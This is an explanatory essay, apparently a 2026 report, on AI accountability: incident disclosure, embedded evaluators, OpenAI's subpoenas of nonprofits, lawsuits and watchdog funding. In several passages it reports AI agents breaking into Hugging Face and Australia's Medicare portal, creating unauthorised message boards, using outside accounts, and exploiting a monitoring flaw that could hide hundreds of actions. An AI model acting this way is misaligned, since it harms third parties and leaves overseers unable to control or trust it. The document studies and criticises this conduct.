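METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They didn't catch the model lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

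The investigators admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted the report and handled redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR had made a similar compromise in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, where it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

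METR has called for broader investigations after serious incidents. These investigations would examine how training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Other incidents of 2026

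Three other cases became known later, although the events in all of them began before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Incident | Date of event | When the developer knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July |
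| Intrusions involving Google | May | By September | Google confirmed them in September, after a *Wall Street Journal* report |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |

The Google case belongs with investigative reporting, because Google confirmed what a newspaper had already published. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the government 84 days after the incident and had known about it for part of that time.

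The dates alone don't show that any of the companies broke a promise. None of the eight White House pledges commits a company to keeping its agents inside a test environment. The closest pledge, to share information about risks, sets no deadline, so even OpenAI's slow notice to Australia doesn't clearly contradict it. A company's own framework or public statements may be stricter.

Governments also find problems through their own testing. In August the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. METR cites the report as evidence that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. That evidence gives some support to OpenAI's complaint that California is singling it out for an industry-wide problem, but it is irrelevant to whether OpenAI kept its own promises.

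### Why companies report themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures nine days apart. SB 53 may have played a part, since it penalises developers that fail to report a critical safety incident. But those reports go to the state, so the law doesn't explain why a company would publish a long account of its own mistakes.

Victims put more direct pressure on a company. By 28 July OpenAI had found that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. It said it would notify the services' owners. With each notice, someone outside the company learns what happened and may publish it. Hugging Face had already done so, and the server name in its files might have led it to OpenAI anyway.

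Staff can also make an incident hard to hide. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. When that many people know about a problem, and some have already warned executives about monitoring, managers have to assume a reporter will hear of it.

These pressures fit the cynical view that companies disclose what is about to come out anyway and use the chance to describe it in their own words. OpenAI's first announcement called the unreleased model "pre-release". A week later, the company said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The change may have been an honest correction, since OpenAI had labelled its first findings preliminary, but for that week the public had only OpenAI's description.

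There is also good evidence that OpenAI was candid. It named itself the day after it made the connection. Its August report includes the advice not to stop the test on 27 June, which Hugging Face could not have discovered. If OpenAI had wanted only to get ahead of the news, it could have left that out, though it may have expected employees to reveal it.

Anthropic's disclosure can also be read both ways. It reported breaches going back to April, but it did so just after OpenAI's admission, when another confession would attract less attention. The motive matters because a company that only wants to get ahead of the news will stay silent about a breach that has no victim and that few employees know about. Larkfield's nine-day test would be such a breach if it harmed nobody.

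### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access to its internal systems and might find such a breach before anyone is harmed. In September, Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman also pledged "employee-like access". Outsiders can check these promises unusually well because evaluators can publish the terms they get.

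OpenAI had already tried a limited version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff and worked on devices that never left the building. They found several flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, on 22 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators couldn't independently reveal those redactions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

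Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. OpenAI's summer pilot hadn't allowed evaluators to disclose this.

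Later in October Anthropic gave METR much better terms. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed. But the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

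On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

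Critics say these arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access doesn't meet the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a separate accord with the White House and didn't mention Altman's promise.

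The critics are right that this is less access than an employee has, since employees aren't usually limited to discussing the company with approved colleagues or barred from reading its internal messages. But Altman's pledge seems to have had no deadline, and OpenAI calls this a first phase, so for now the pledge is unmet rather than clearly broken. Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that OpenAI could offer more.

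The limits on talking to staff matter most for finding broken promises. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers at least know the question is open. But if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the evaluators, for example to report a skipped test, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

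## Subpoenas, lawsuits and insurance

Embedded evaluators accept limits on what they publish in exchange for access. Watchdogs that work from public documents don't, but a developer can still subpoena them. A subpoena is an order to hand over documents or testify. In a US federal lawsuit, a lawyer for either side can issue one without first asking a judge, and the recipient needn't be part of the case or have done anything unlawful. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company in its legal battle with Elon Musk.

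### What OpenAI asked for

On 19 August 2025 a process server went to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and then the only employee of the Midas Project. Johnston was travelling, so he received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for the group and one for him personally. According to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a report for The Verge, OpenAI asked who had funded the group, how much each donor gave and when. It also asked for every document and message the group had about OpenAI's governance and structure, which OpenAI was then trying to change to give its for-profit business more freedom.

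Encode, which had worked on SB 53, received its subpoena the same month, while California's legislature was still debating the bill. A sheriff's deputy delivered another to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he sat down to dinner. Mowshowitz reproduces all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. Six concern Musk, people who might have been working with him, or bids to buy OpenAI. The other three aren't limited to those subjects and cover all of Encode's funding sources, everything it had about OpenAI's governance, and everything about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

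OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk. He was suing to stop its restructuring, and in mid-August a federal judge let OpenAI countersue him over alleged harassment and a "sham" takeover bid, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). Proof that Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the company might have helped that claim. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and hadn't fully disclosed its funding. He said this "raises legitimate questions about what is going on", according to Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025).

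Encode and the Midas Project both deny taking money from Musk. Calvin says Encode has never spoken to Musk. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded the Midas Project, he would have replied "man I wish". Kwon found it suspicious that the Midas Project was so new. Johnston answered that it was 19 months old, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. It was therefore founded close to Musk's first suit against OpenAI, in early 2024. Kwon was right about the timing, but that is very weak evidence that Musk paid for the group.

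Another lead was even weaker. OpenAI suspected a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly owners explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, accepted that the company could seek evidence about Musk from outsiders if its requests were narrow and well founded, but he thought these were neither. Encode's brief already contained information about its funding, and three of the other groups, including the Midas Project, hadn't filed a brief in the case. All of these groups had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of them on that campaign, so he isn't neutral, but anyone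 can check whether a group filed a brief.

Kwon replied that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. This explains why the requests were broad, but not why they covered SB 53, a transparency bill. Asking for every donor has some connection to Musk's lawsuit, because Musk could have given money through someone else. Encode's emails to legislators about the bill have a much less obvious connection. OpenAI also reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small legal nonprofit, for its documents on two other California bills.

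The requests alone can't show whether OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, suggested that aggressive outside lawyers might have drafted them without much supervision. But once the subpoenas became public, Kwon defended them instead of blaming the lawyers and apologising. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might end his career, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

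### How the requests ended

Someone who receives a federal subpoena for documents can object in writing. The sender must then drop the request or ask a judge to enforce it. Encode objected and refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. In October Kwon wrote that most of the company's questions remained unanswered, but "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." (Discovery is the evidence-gathering stage of a lawsuit.) Lawyers also told Johnston that he didn't have to produce everything, and as of October he hadn't.

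The court had meanwhile grown wary of OpenAI's wider search for evidence. In August, a judge who had allowed the company to investigate Musk's takeover bid said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. At the end of the month, a magistrate judge ruled that further discovery about the bid and any part Meta played in it would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Critics often cite this ruling as a rebuke of OpenAI's treatment of the nonprofits. It supports their complaint that OpenAI was asking for too much, but it concerned the takeover bid, not Encode's emails.

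OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. Musk's case went to trial the following spring. On 18 May 2026 the judge dismissed his claims after a jury found that he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The outcome therefore didn't depend on who had funded OpenAI's critics.

### What the subpoenas cost

Even a subpoena that produces no documents can be expensive. The recipient needs a lawyer to identify improper requests, and then has to search its files for anything it must produce. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so a $30,000 legal bill would have used more than 40% of a year's income. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge that OpenAI could have shown good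 faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

Meta, which has a large legal department, also received a subpoena from OpenAI and called the request "overly burdensome", according to Fortune (2025). At the Midas Project, the only person tracking AI companies' policies also had to deal with the group's own subpoena.

The requests also threatened to expose the groups' sources. The OpenAI Files, which the Midas Project had published with the Tech Oversight Project, drew partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston said that answering in full would have given the company, in effect, a list of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI apparently never got that list. But a former employee thinking of calling a watchdog now knows that the company may ask for the emails, and the watchdog can't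 promise that a judge will block the request. American courts usually give reporters some protection against naming sources, but a nonprofit tracker is less certain to get it.

Johnston says he then tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one of them citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told The Verge. He didn't name the insurers.

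An insurer might refuse because a public dispute with a rich company can make a legal claim more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small watchdog normally has a 2% chance each year of needing a $500,000 legal defence. The insurer's expected cost is $10,000 a year. If a dispute raises the chance to 10%, the expected cost rises to $50,000, more than two-thirds of the Midas Project's income in the year before the subpoena. A group can therefore become uninsurable even if nobody has sued it or found a mistake in its work.

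An uninsured watchdog group has a strong reason to report only changes to policy pages and to drop accurate claims that a company might contest, such as an accusation that the company broke its own rules.

### X's suits against research groups

Grimmelmann compared OpenAI's subpoenas to Musk's litigation against nonprofits that criticised X. Those nonprofits were defendants, so they risked more than having to hand over documents.

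X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023. The group had reported that hate speech was spreading on the platform, and X blamed the reports for millions of dollars in lost advertising. X claimed that the group had broken its terms of service by collecting posts automatically and had gained improper access to data held by another company. It didn't sue for libel, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer threw out the case, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

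Media Matters, which monitors conservative media, fared much worse. In November 2023 it published screenshots of major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts on X. X sued in a federal court in Texas, alleging that the group had manipulated the accounts it used until such pairings appeared, and that this had interfered with X's advertising contracts. Media Matters laid off at least a dozen staff in May 2024. Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case that August. He also ordered the group to produce documents about its donors, but an appeals court put that order on hold. In July 2025, with the case unresolved, the *New York Times* reported that Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees and had considered closing.

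That sum would have funded the Midas Project for 200 years at its earlier income. X's Texas suit accounts for only part of it, because Media Matters was in other legal fights at the time.

The two groups fared differently partly because of where X sued. Many states have laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), suits meant to silence critics by making them pay for a defence. California's law lets a person sued over speech on a public issue ask the judge to strike the claims early. The plaintiff must then show a real chance of winning, and if it can't, it normally pays the defendant's legal fees. Breyer applied this law to X's state-law claims. Texas has a similar law, but the federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled in 2019 that the law doesn't apply in federal courts.

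Neither law would have helped Encode or the Midas Project much, because anti-SLAPP laws are mainly a way to get rid of legal claims, and OpenAI had subpoenaed the two groups without making a claim against either. A group subpoenaed in a lawsuit it isn't part of has to rely on the ordinary rules, which require the sender to avoid imposing an undue burden and let a judge order the sender to pay if it doesn't. The group can also argue that the Constitution protects its donors and private discussions, but it needs a lawyer to make either argument.

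### Nonprofits as plaintiffs

LASST, one of the groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed, sued the company at the end of September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. It wants a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission and to make the company change development practices that LASST calls unsafe. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the attack was a serious incident but called the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

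OpenAI's agents didn't break into LASST's systems, so the group has to show that the attack harmed it in another way. It says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that staff time an organisation diverts to counter an unfair business practice can count as a loss under the state's unfair-competition law. Federal courts are stricter, which may be why LASST chose a state court. The argument is still open to challenge, because explaining the legal dangers of AI is close to what a group like LASST does anyway.

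Later that autumn the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen and two other groups filed a much broader suit in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX AI business. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups want to block the companies' development of AI models, which they say poses catastrophic risks. None of the five companies immediately responded to CBS.

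The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of a disastrous outcome. Such statements may show that executives knew of a danger, but not that a company broke a promise. If the suit succeeds on this basis, executives will have a reason to say less about risks in public.

So far, the two suits seem to rest mostly on what was already public. LASST's figure of roughly 700 agents, for example, matches the count METR and Redwood published a month earlier. If either suit survives the companies' attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs could uncover something new by demanding internal documents and questioning staff under oath. LASST could ask for the records from 27 June 2026, when on-call staff at OpenAI advised against stopping a cybersecurity test, and for anything that shows whether the company's monitoring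 matched its public assurances. METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, but that agreement wouldn't bind a court.

Musk's case shows that judges will order OpenAI to disclose sensitive records. In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson told the company to produce documents about Sam Altman's brief removal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reports that three months later he ordered Ilya Sutskever to hand over the "Brockman memo", which had been thought to delete itself. Records can also pass from one case to another. MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* describes an order to give copyright plaintiffs testimony from the Musk litigation.

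A document that reaches the plaintiffs' lawyers doesn't necessarily reach the public. Companies usually get a court order that keeps sensitive material confidential, and outsiders see only what the parties later file openly or use at trial. Most civil cases settle before trial. Musk, who could afford to keep going, took about two years to get from his first suit to a trial.

A nonprofit that sues also exposes itself to the same kind of demand. LASST bases its claim partly on the resources it diverted, so OpenAI can ask for records of LASST's spending and staff time. OpenAI could also try again for some of the documents it wanted in 2025, and LASST, as a plaintiff, could no longer object that it had nothing to do with the case.

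## Who pays for watchdogs and AI reporting

OpenAI asked its critics to name their donors because it suspected that Elon Musk was paying them. Readers also have reason to ask who funds a watchdog, because a funder can influence which companies it examines and how harshly it judges them. Newsrooms that cover AI developers may also depend on money from those developers or from foundations.

### What the groups live on

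The Midas Project had one full-time employee, Tyler Johnston, when OpenAI subpoenaed it in August 2025. In an early comment on *Tyler Johnston*, a page on the funding site Manifund, he said the group had about $50,000 in reserves plus pending grants, enough for about a year. Its launch post had asked for individual donations and volunteers. A friend's appeal for the group and the legal nonprofit LASST had raised $490 from five people, according to the donation page *The Midas Project*.

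AI Lab Watch was even smaller. Zach Stein-Perlman ran it alone and without funding. A tracker like that can stop whenever its author turns to something else.

METR lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leaders and a policy team. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. Its first large grant came through a collaborative funding initiative and, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), supported parallel work at the research institute RAND.

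The Future of Life Institute is far richer. Its *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million given to other charities. The remaining $19.5 million went to its own work and was about 260 times what the Midas Project took in during the year before the subpoena. The institute spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications and $5.0 million on payroll. The accounts don't show how much it spent on the AI Safety Index, which is one of several projects.

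### Dependence on a few foundations

A group that relies on one or two foundations might avoid criticising them or the other groups they support. It might also study the risks its funders care about and neglect the rest.

One donor, evidently the Lightcone Foundation, provided 99% of the Future of Life Institute's revenue in 2025. The foundation gave $45.2 million and has the institute's executive director on its board. The money probably came originally from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page calls him its largest donor by far and says part of his 2021 gift serves as an endowment. Tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show contributions of $671 million in 2021, up from less than $500,000 in 2020.

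The institute says Buterin has no role in its decisions. If its money does come from an endowment that its own circle controls, outside donors cannot easily cut its funding, whether to punish it for an unwelcome report or because the quality of its work has declined.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of several groups in this field. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set it up. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, received a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, according to its *Funders* page.

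AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the effects of automated systems, argues that funding on the scale of Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety research sets the agenda. It complains that superintelligence has displaced corporate accountability and environmental damage as the urgent issue.

There is some evidence that funders influence which promises watchdogs check. The groups that follow safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, while reporters and AI Forensics did most of the work on Grok's sexualised images. But the frameworks also contain unusually specific promises, so a watchdog without funders focused on catastrophic risks might choose to follow them too. The Future of Life Institute also grades companies on current harms.

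### Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first funding round. Tallinn also sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute, has donated to the institute in the past, and is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to funding for METR. If such ties affected their judgment, watchdogs would be expected to treat Anthropic more gently than its competitors.

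Anthropic comes first in the AI Safety Index, but this is weak evidence that the index grades donors' companies more softly. Wang and colleagues, who scored the White House commitments by a different method, put Anthropic three points behind OpenAI. The index's reviewers also sharply criticised Anthropic for dropping its pause pledge. Musk paid for the institute's first grant programme, yet his company xAI failed the index.

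A better test would compare the grades that reviewers with and without ties to Anthropic give the same evidence. Outsiders can't run it because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their wealth was worth $37.8 billion. At November's offer price, that had nearly tripled to $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at the listing at about $1.5 trillion, well above the $1.1 trillion implied by The Tech Portal's share count.

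Other staff may have pledged about $23 billion more, and Anthropic might add $53 billion by matching their gifts, according to TechCrunch estimates in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. TechCrunch's interviews suggest much of the money will go to AI safety groups and others linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Just 0.1% of the staff pledges would be $23 million, more than the Future of Life Institute spent on its own work in 2025.

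The listing has given these pledges a market price, but most haven't been turned into cash yet. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Any effect on watchdogs' reports would therefore still be hard to see.

Anthropic matches the gifts in its own shares, at up to three for one. A charity that kept such shares would lose money if its report on the company lowered their price. Anthropic's framework requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Transformer reported that Holden Karnofsky, who led the framework's latest revision, has written that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers.

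The essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes a loop in which people from effective altruism joined AI companies, became rich and now fund the groups that oversee those companies. Even if no donor asks for anything in return, a group might come to see its donors' view of useful work as correct. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful models, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing her group money to serve Anthropic's interests. The refusal is weak evidence of this, because a funder could also turn the group down if it thought the campaign wouldn't work.

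### Dependence on the companies for access

An evaluator that works inside a developer can lose its access if it embarrasses the company, so one would expect it to write cautiously and give little attention to the company's own conduct.

The evidence for this bias is stronger because some of it comes from METR itself. Its investigators admitted that worry about future invitations had affected how they wrote their Hugging Face report, which also mostly left out OpenAI's conduct. Nothing public suggests they suppressed a finding.

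METR takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, though it uses a lot of free computing from the companies it assesses. Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in older industries. Fees from developers would make Apollo less dependent on philanthropists, but it would then have clients to lose, and auditors who exposed corporate fraud often lost theirs.

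Outsiders may not learn when a company threatens an evaluator's access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information into six levels of secrecy and lists funding and relationships with developers among the subjects covered. The Midas Project has no such access to lose, so within five days of a release it could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework, but it couldn't check the accusation against OpenAI's internal records.

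### Newsrooms

The best quantitative evidence that revenue can affect safety coverage comes from advertising. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante, Knight and Sen (2021) found that American newspapers wrote less about safety recalls by carmakers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Competition from other newspapers reduced this bias, while competition for advertising from online platforms increased it.

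Recalls suit such a study because the government keeps a list of them, which lets researchers count the ones newspapers didn't cover. Nobody has a similar list of broken AI promises.

AI developers now pay many publishers for the right to use their articles. OpenAI signed a licence with the Associated Press in 2023. In 2024 it signed others with News Corp (owner of the *Wall Street Journal*), Vox Media (then the owner of The Verge), *The Atlantic*, and Condé Nast (owner of *The New Yorker*). The *Journal* reported that News Corp's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Staff unions at Vox Media and *The Atlantic* objected to the agreements.

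These publishers have still covered OpenAI's failures, though they would do so less if licences worked like car advertising. The *Journal* investigated the firing of the three safety researchers and broke the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *The New Yorker* published the figure of 1% to 2% for the Superalignment team's computing power, The Verge reported on the subpoenas, and *The Atlantic* ran David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture.

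There is no known case of a publisher softening a story about a broken safety promise because of a licence. But prominent stories are a poor test, because a publisher that wanted to please OpenAI would more likely drop a minor story that no competitor had. Unlike an advertiser, which can cancel at short notice, a company with a five-year licence has the most influence over a publisher as renewal approaches.

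A publisher that sues a developer has the opposite incentive, since unflattering coverage of the developer might help the publisher in public or in settlement talks. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in December 2023. It has since licensed articles to Amazon, which builds its own models and has invested heavily in Anthropic. The *Times* and the *Journal* had different financial interests in OpenAI, but they published damaging stories about it on consecutive days in September 2026. Those interests don't seem to have determined whether either newspaper published.

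Philanthropy also pays for some AI reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds fellowships that place reporters in established newsrooms, and it publishes Transformer. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder and that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has given money to Tarbell. If a Tarbell fellow criticises a company, the company can fairly point out that some of Tarbell's funders also support its critics, though the host newsroom's editors decide what to print.

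One would expect such funding to lead to more stories about catastrophic risk and fewer about the funders. Transformer's article on Anthropic's wealth is evidence against the second effect, because it includes Elmore's accusation against Coefficient. But one article isn't enough to tell, and nobody seems to have compared fellows' stories with those of colleagues on ordinary salaries.

### More watchdogs, or another interest group

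Wiblin argues that accountability work has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved, because many people inside AI companies want to do the right thing and executives fear losing staff who come to see their employer as the villain. He also thinks events may move too fast for legislation, so society needs people who can quickly explain what a company has done wrong.

Several cases support him. A few people got OpenAI and Google to retreat from their non-disparagement clauses by speaking publicly, and Stein-Perlman showed on his website that xAI had exceeded its own limit on lying.

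But these examples are successes, and most involved concessions that were easy for a company to make. Anthropic has not restored its pause pledge, despite harsh criticism. The reports about OpenAI's missing computing power came after it had disbanded the team. Wiblin also works for 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder has long been Coefficient Giving, so he is arguing for the expansion of a field his employer belongs to.

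More money could pay for daily copies of policy pages, repeated tests of models, and a lawyer when a subpoena arrives, but it wouldn't let a tracker see a company's test schedule.

Critics see these groups as a lobby. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, described Anthropic as part of a network of "AI doomers" who want more government power, according to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*. The groups do share funders, staff and data. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, investigated the Hugging Face attack for Redwood and now appears on METR's staff list. When two of these groups agree, their judgments may not be independent.

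But the people and organizations in this network don't act as a single group. The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers and Wiblin have all criticized Anthropic. Funding also matters less when readers can check a claim themselves. They can compare the Midas Project's claims about OpenAI's framework with the framework itself, regardless of who funds the project. Funding matters more when a group assigns letter grades or chooses what not to examine.

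### What would reduce the dependence

Disclosing funding takes little effort, but the groups vary widely in how much they disclose. Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and amount. METR names its main donors but gives no amounts on its funding page, so readers can't tell how much it depends on each one. On its finances page, the Future of Life Institute attributes the gap in its 2025 budget to "funds functioning as an endowment", and it identifies the Lightcone grant only in its accounts.

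Disclosure is useful only if it comes in time. Epoch did not reveal until December 2024 that OpenAI had supported its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on it. Even prompt disclosure does not end a group's dependence on its funders, and it can expose donors to pressure from the company the group criticises.

Funding caps limit how much income a group can lose at once. Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR used to accept donations from AI companies' employees if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. That cap gave METR little protection, because few organisations could lose nearly half their income without firing people. METR now refuses all donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. The published rule doesn't mention investors or former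 employees.

Strict caps on the share of income that can come from one donor suit large groups better than small ones. Under a 10% cap, the Midas Project would need $450,000 from other sources before it could accept a $50,000 grant.

In a pooled fund, a manager distributes the donors' money, so a donor can't easily punish one watchdog for one report, but the watchdog then has to please the manager. Pooling also offers little protection if most of the donors hold shares in the same company, such as Anthropic, because a fall in its share price would shrink all their gifts together. METR takes money from pooled funds, so an Anthropic employee's donation to one could in principle reach METR without the employee directing it there.

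Small donors have the least power over a watchdog, and METR's *Why donate?* page presents a wide range of donors as a protection for its independence. But it is hard to find enough small donors. The five supporters of the Midas Project appeal gave $98 on average, and at that rate it would take about 306 donors to cover a $30,000 legal bill.

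## How long breaches stay hidden, and how many are never found

Whether watchdogs need more money depends partly on how many broken promises they miss and how late they find the rest. Measuring the delay requires five dates for each case: when the company made the promise, when it began breaking the promise, when its managers found out, when the first credible public report appeared, and when the company admitted the breach.

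The other dates help explain the detection lag, which runs from the start of the breach to the first credible report. If Larkfield's managers decided to stop testing after nine days, they knew about the breach at once, and the 92-day lag measures how long it stayed secret. If the testers stopped early and no manager noticed until May, most of the lag passed before the company itself knew. Some cases never get an admission date. For example, after the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026).

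The dates of the Medicare incident are unusually complete because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the agent's access to the early morning of 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, but nobody there read the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI attributed its delay in reporting the access to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident in New York on 23 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal,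 Says Report*.

The public therefore waited 97 days. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the access, at least 29 more before it wrote to the agency, and another 14 before Albanese spoke. OpenAI wasn't responsible for all of that final 14-day delay. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask the company to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement".

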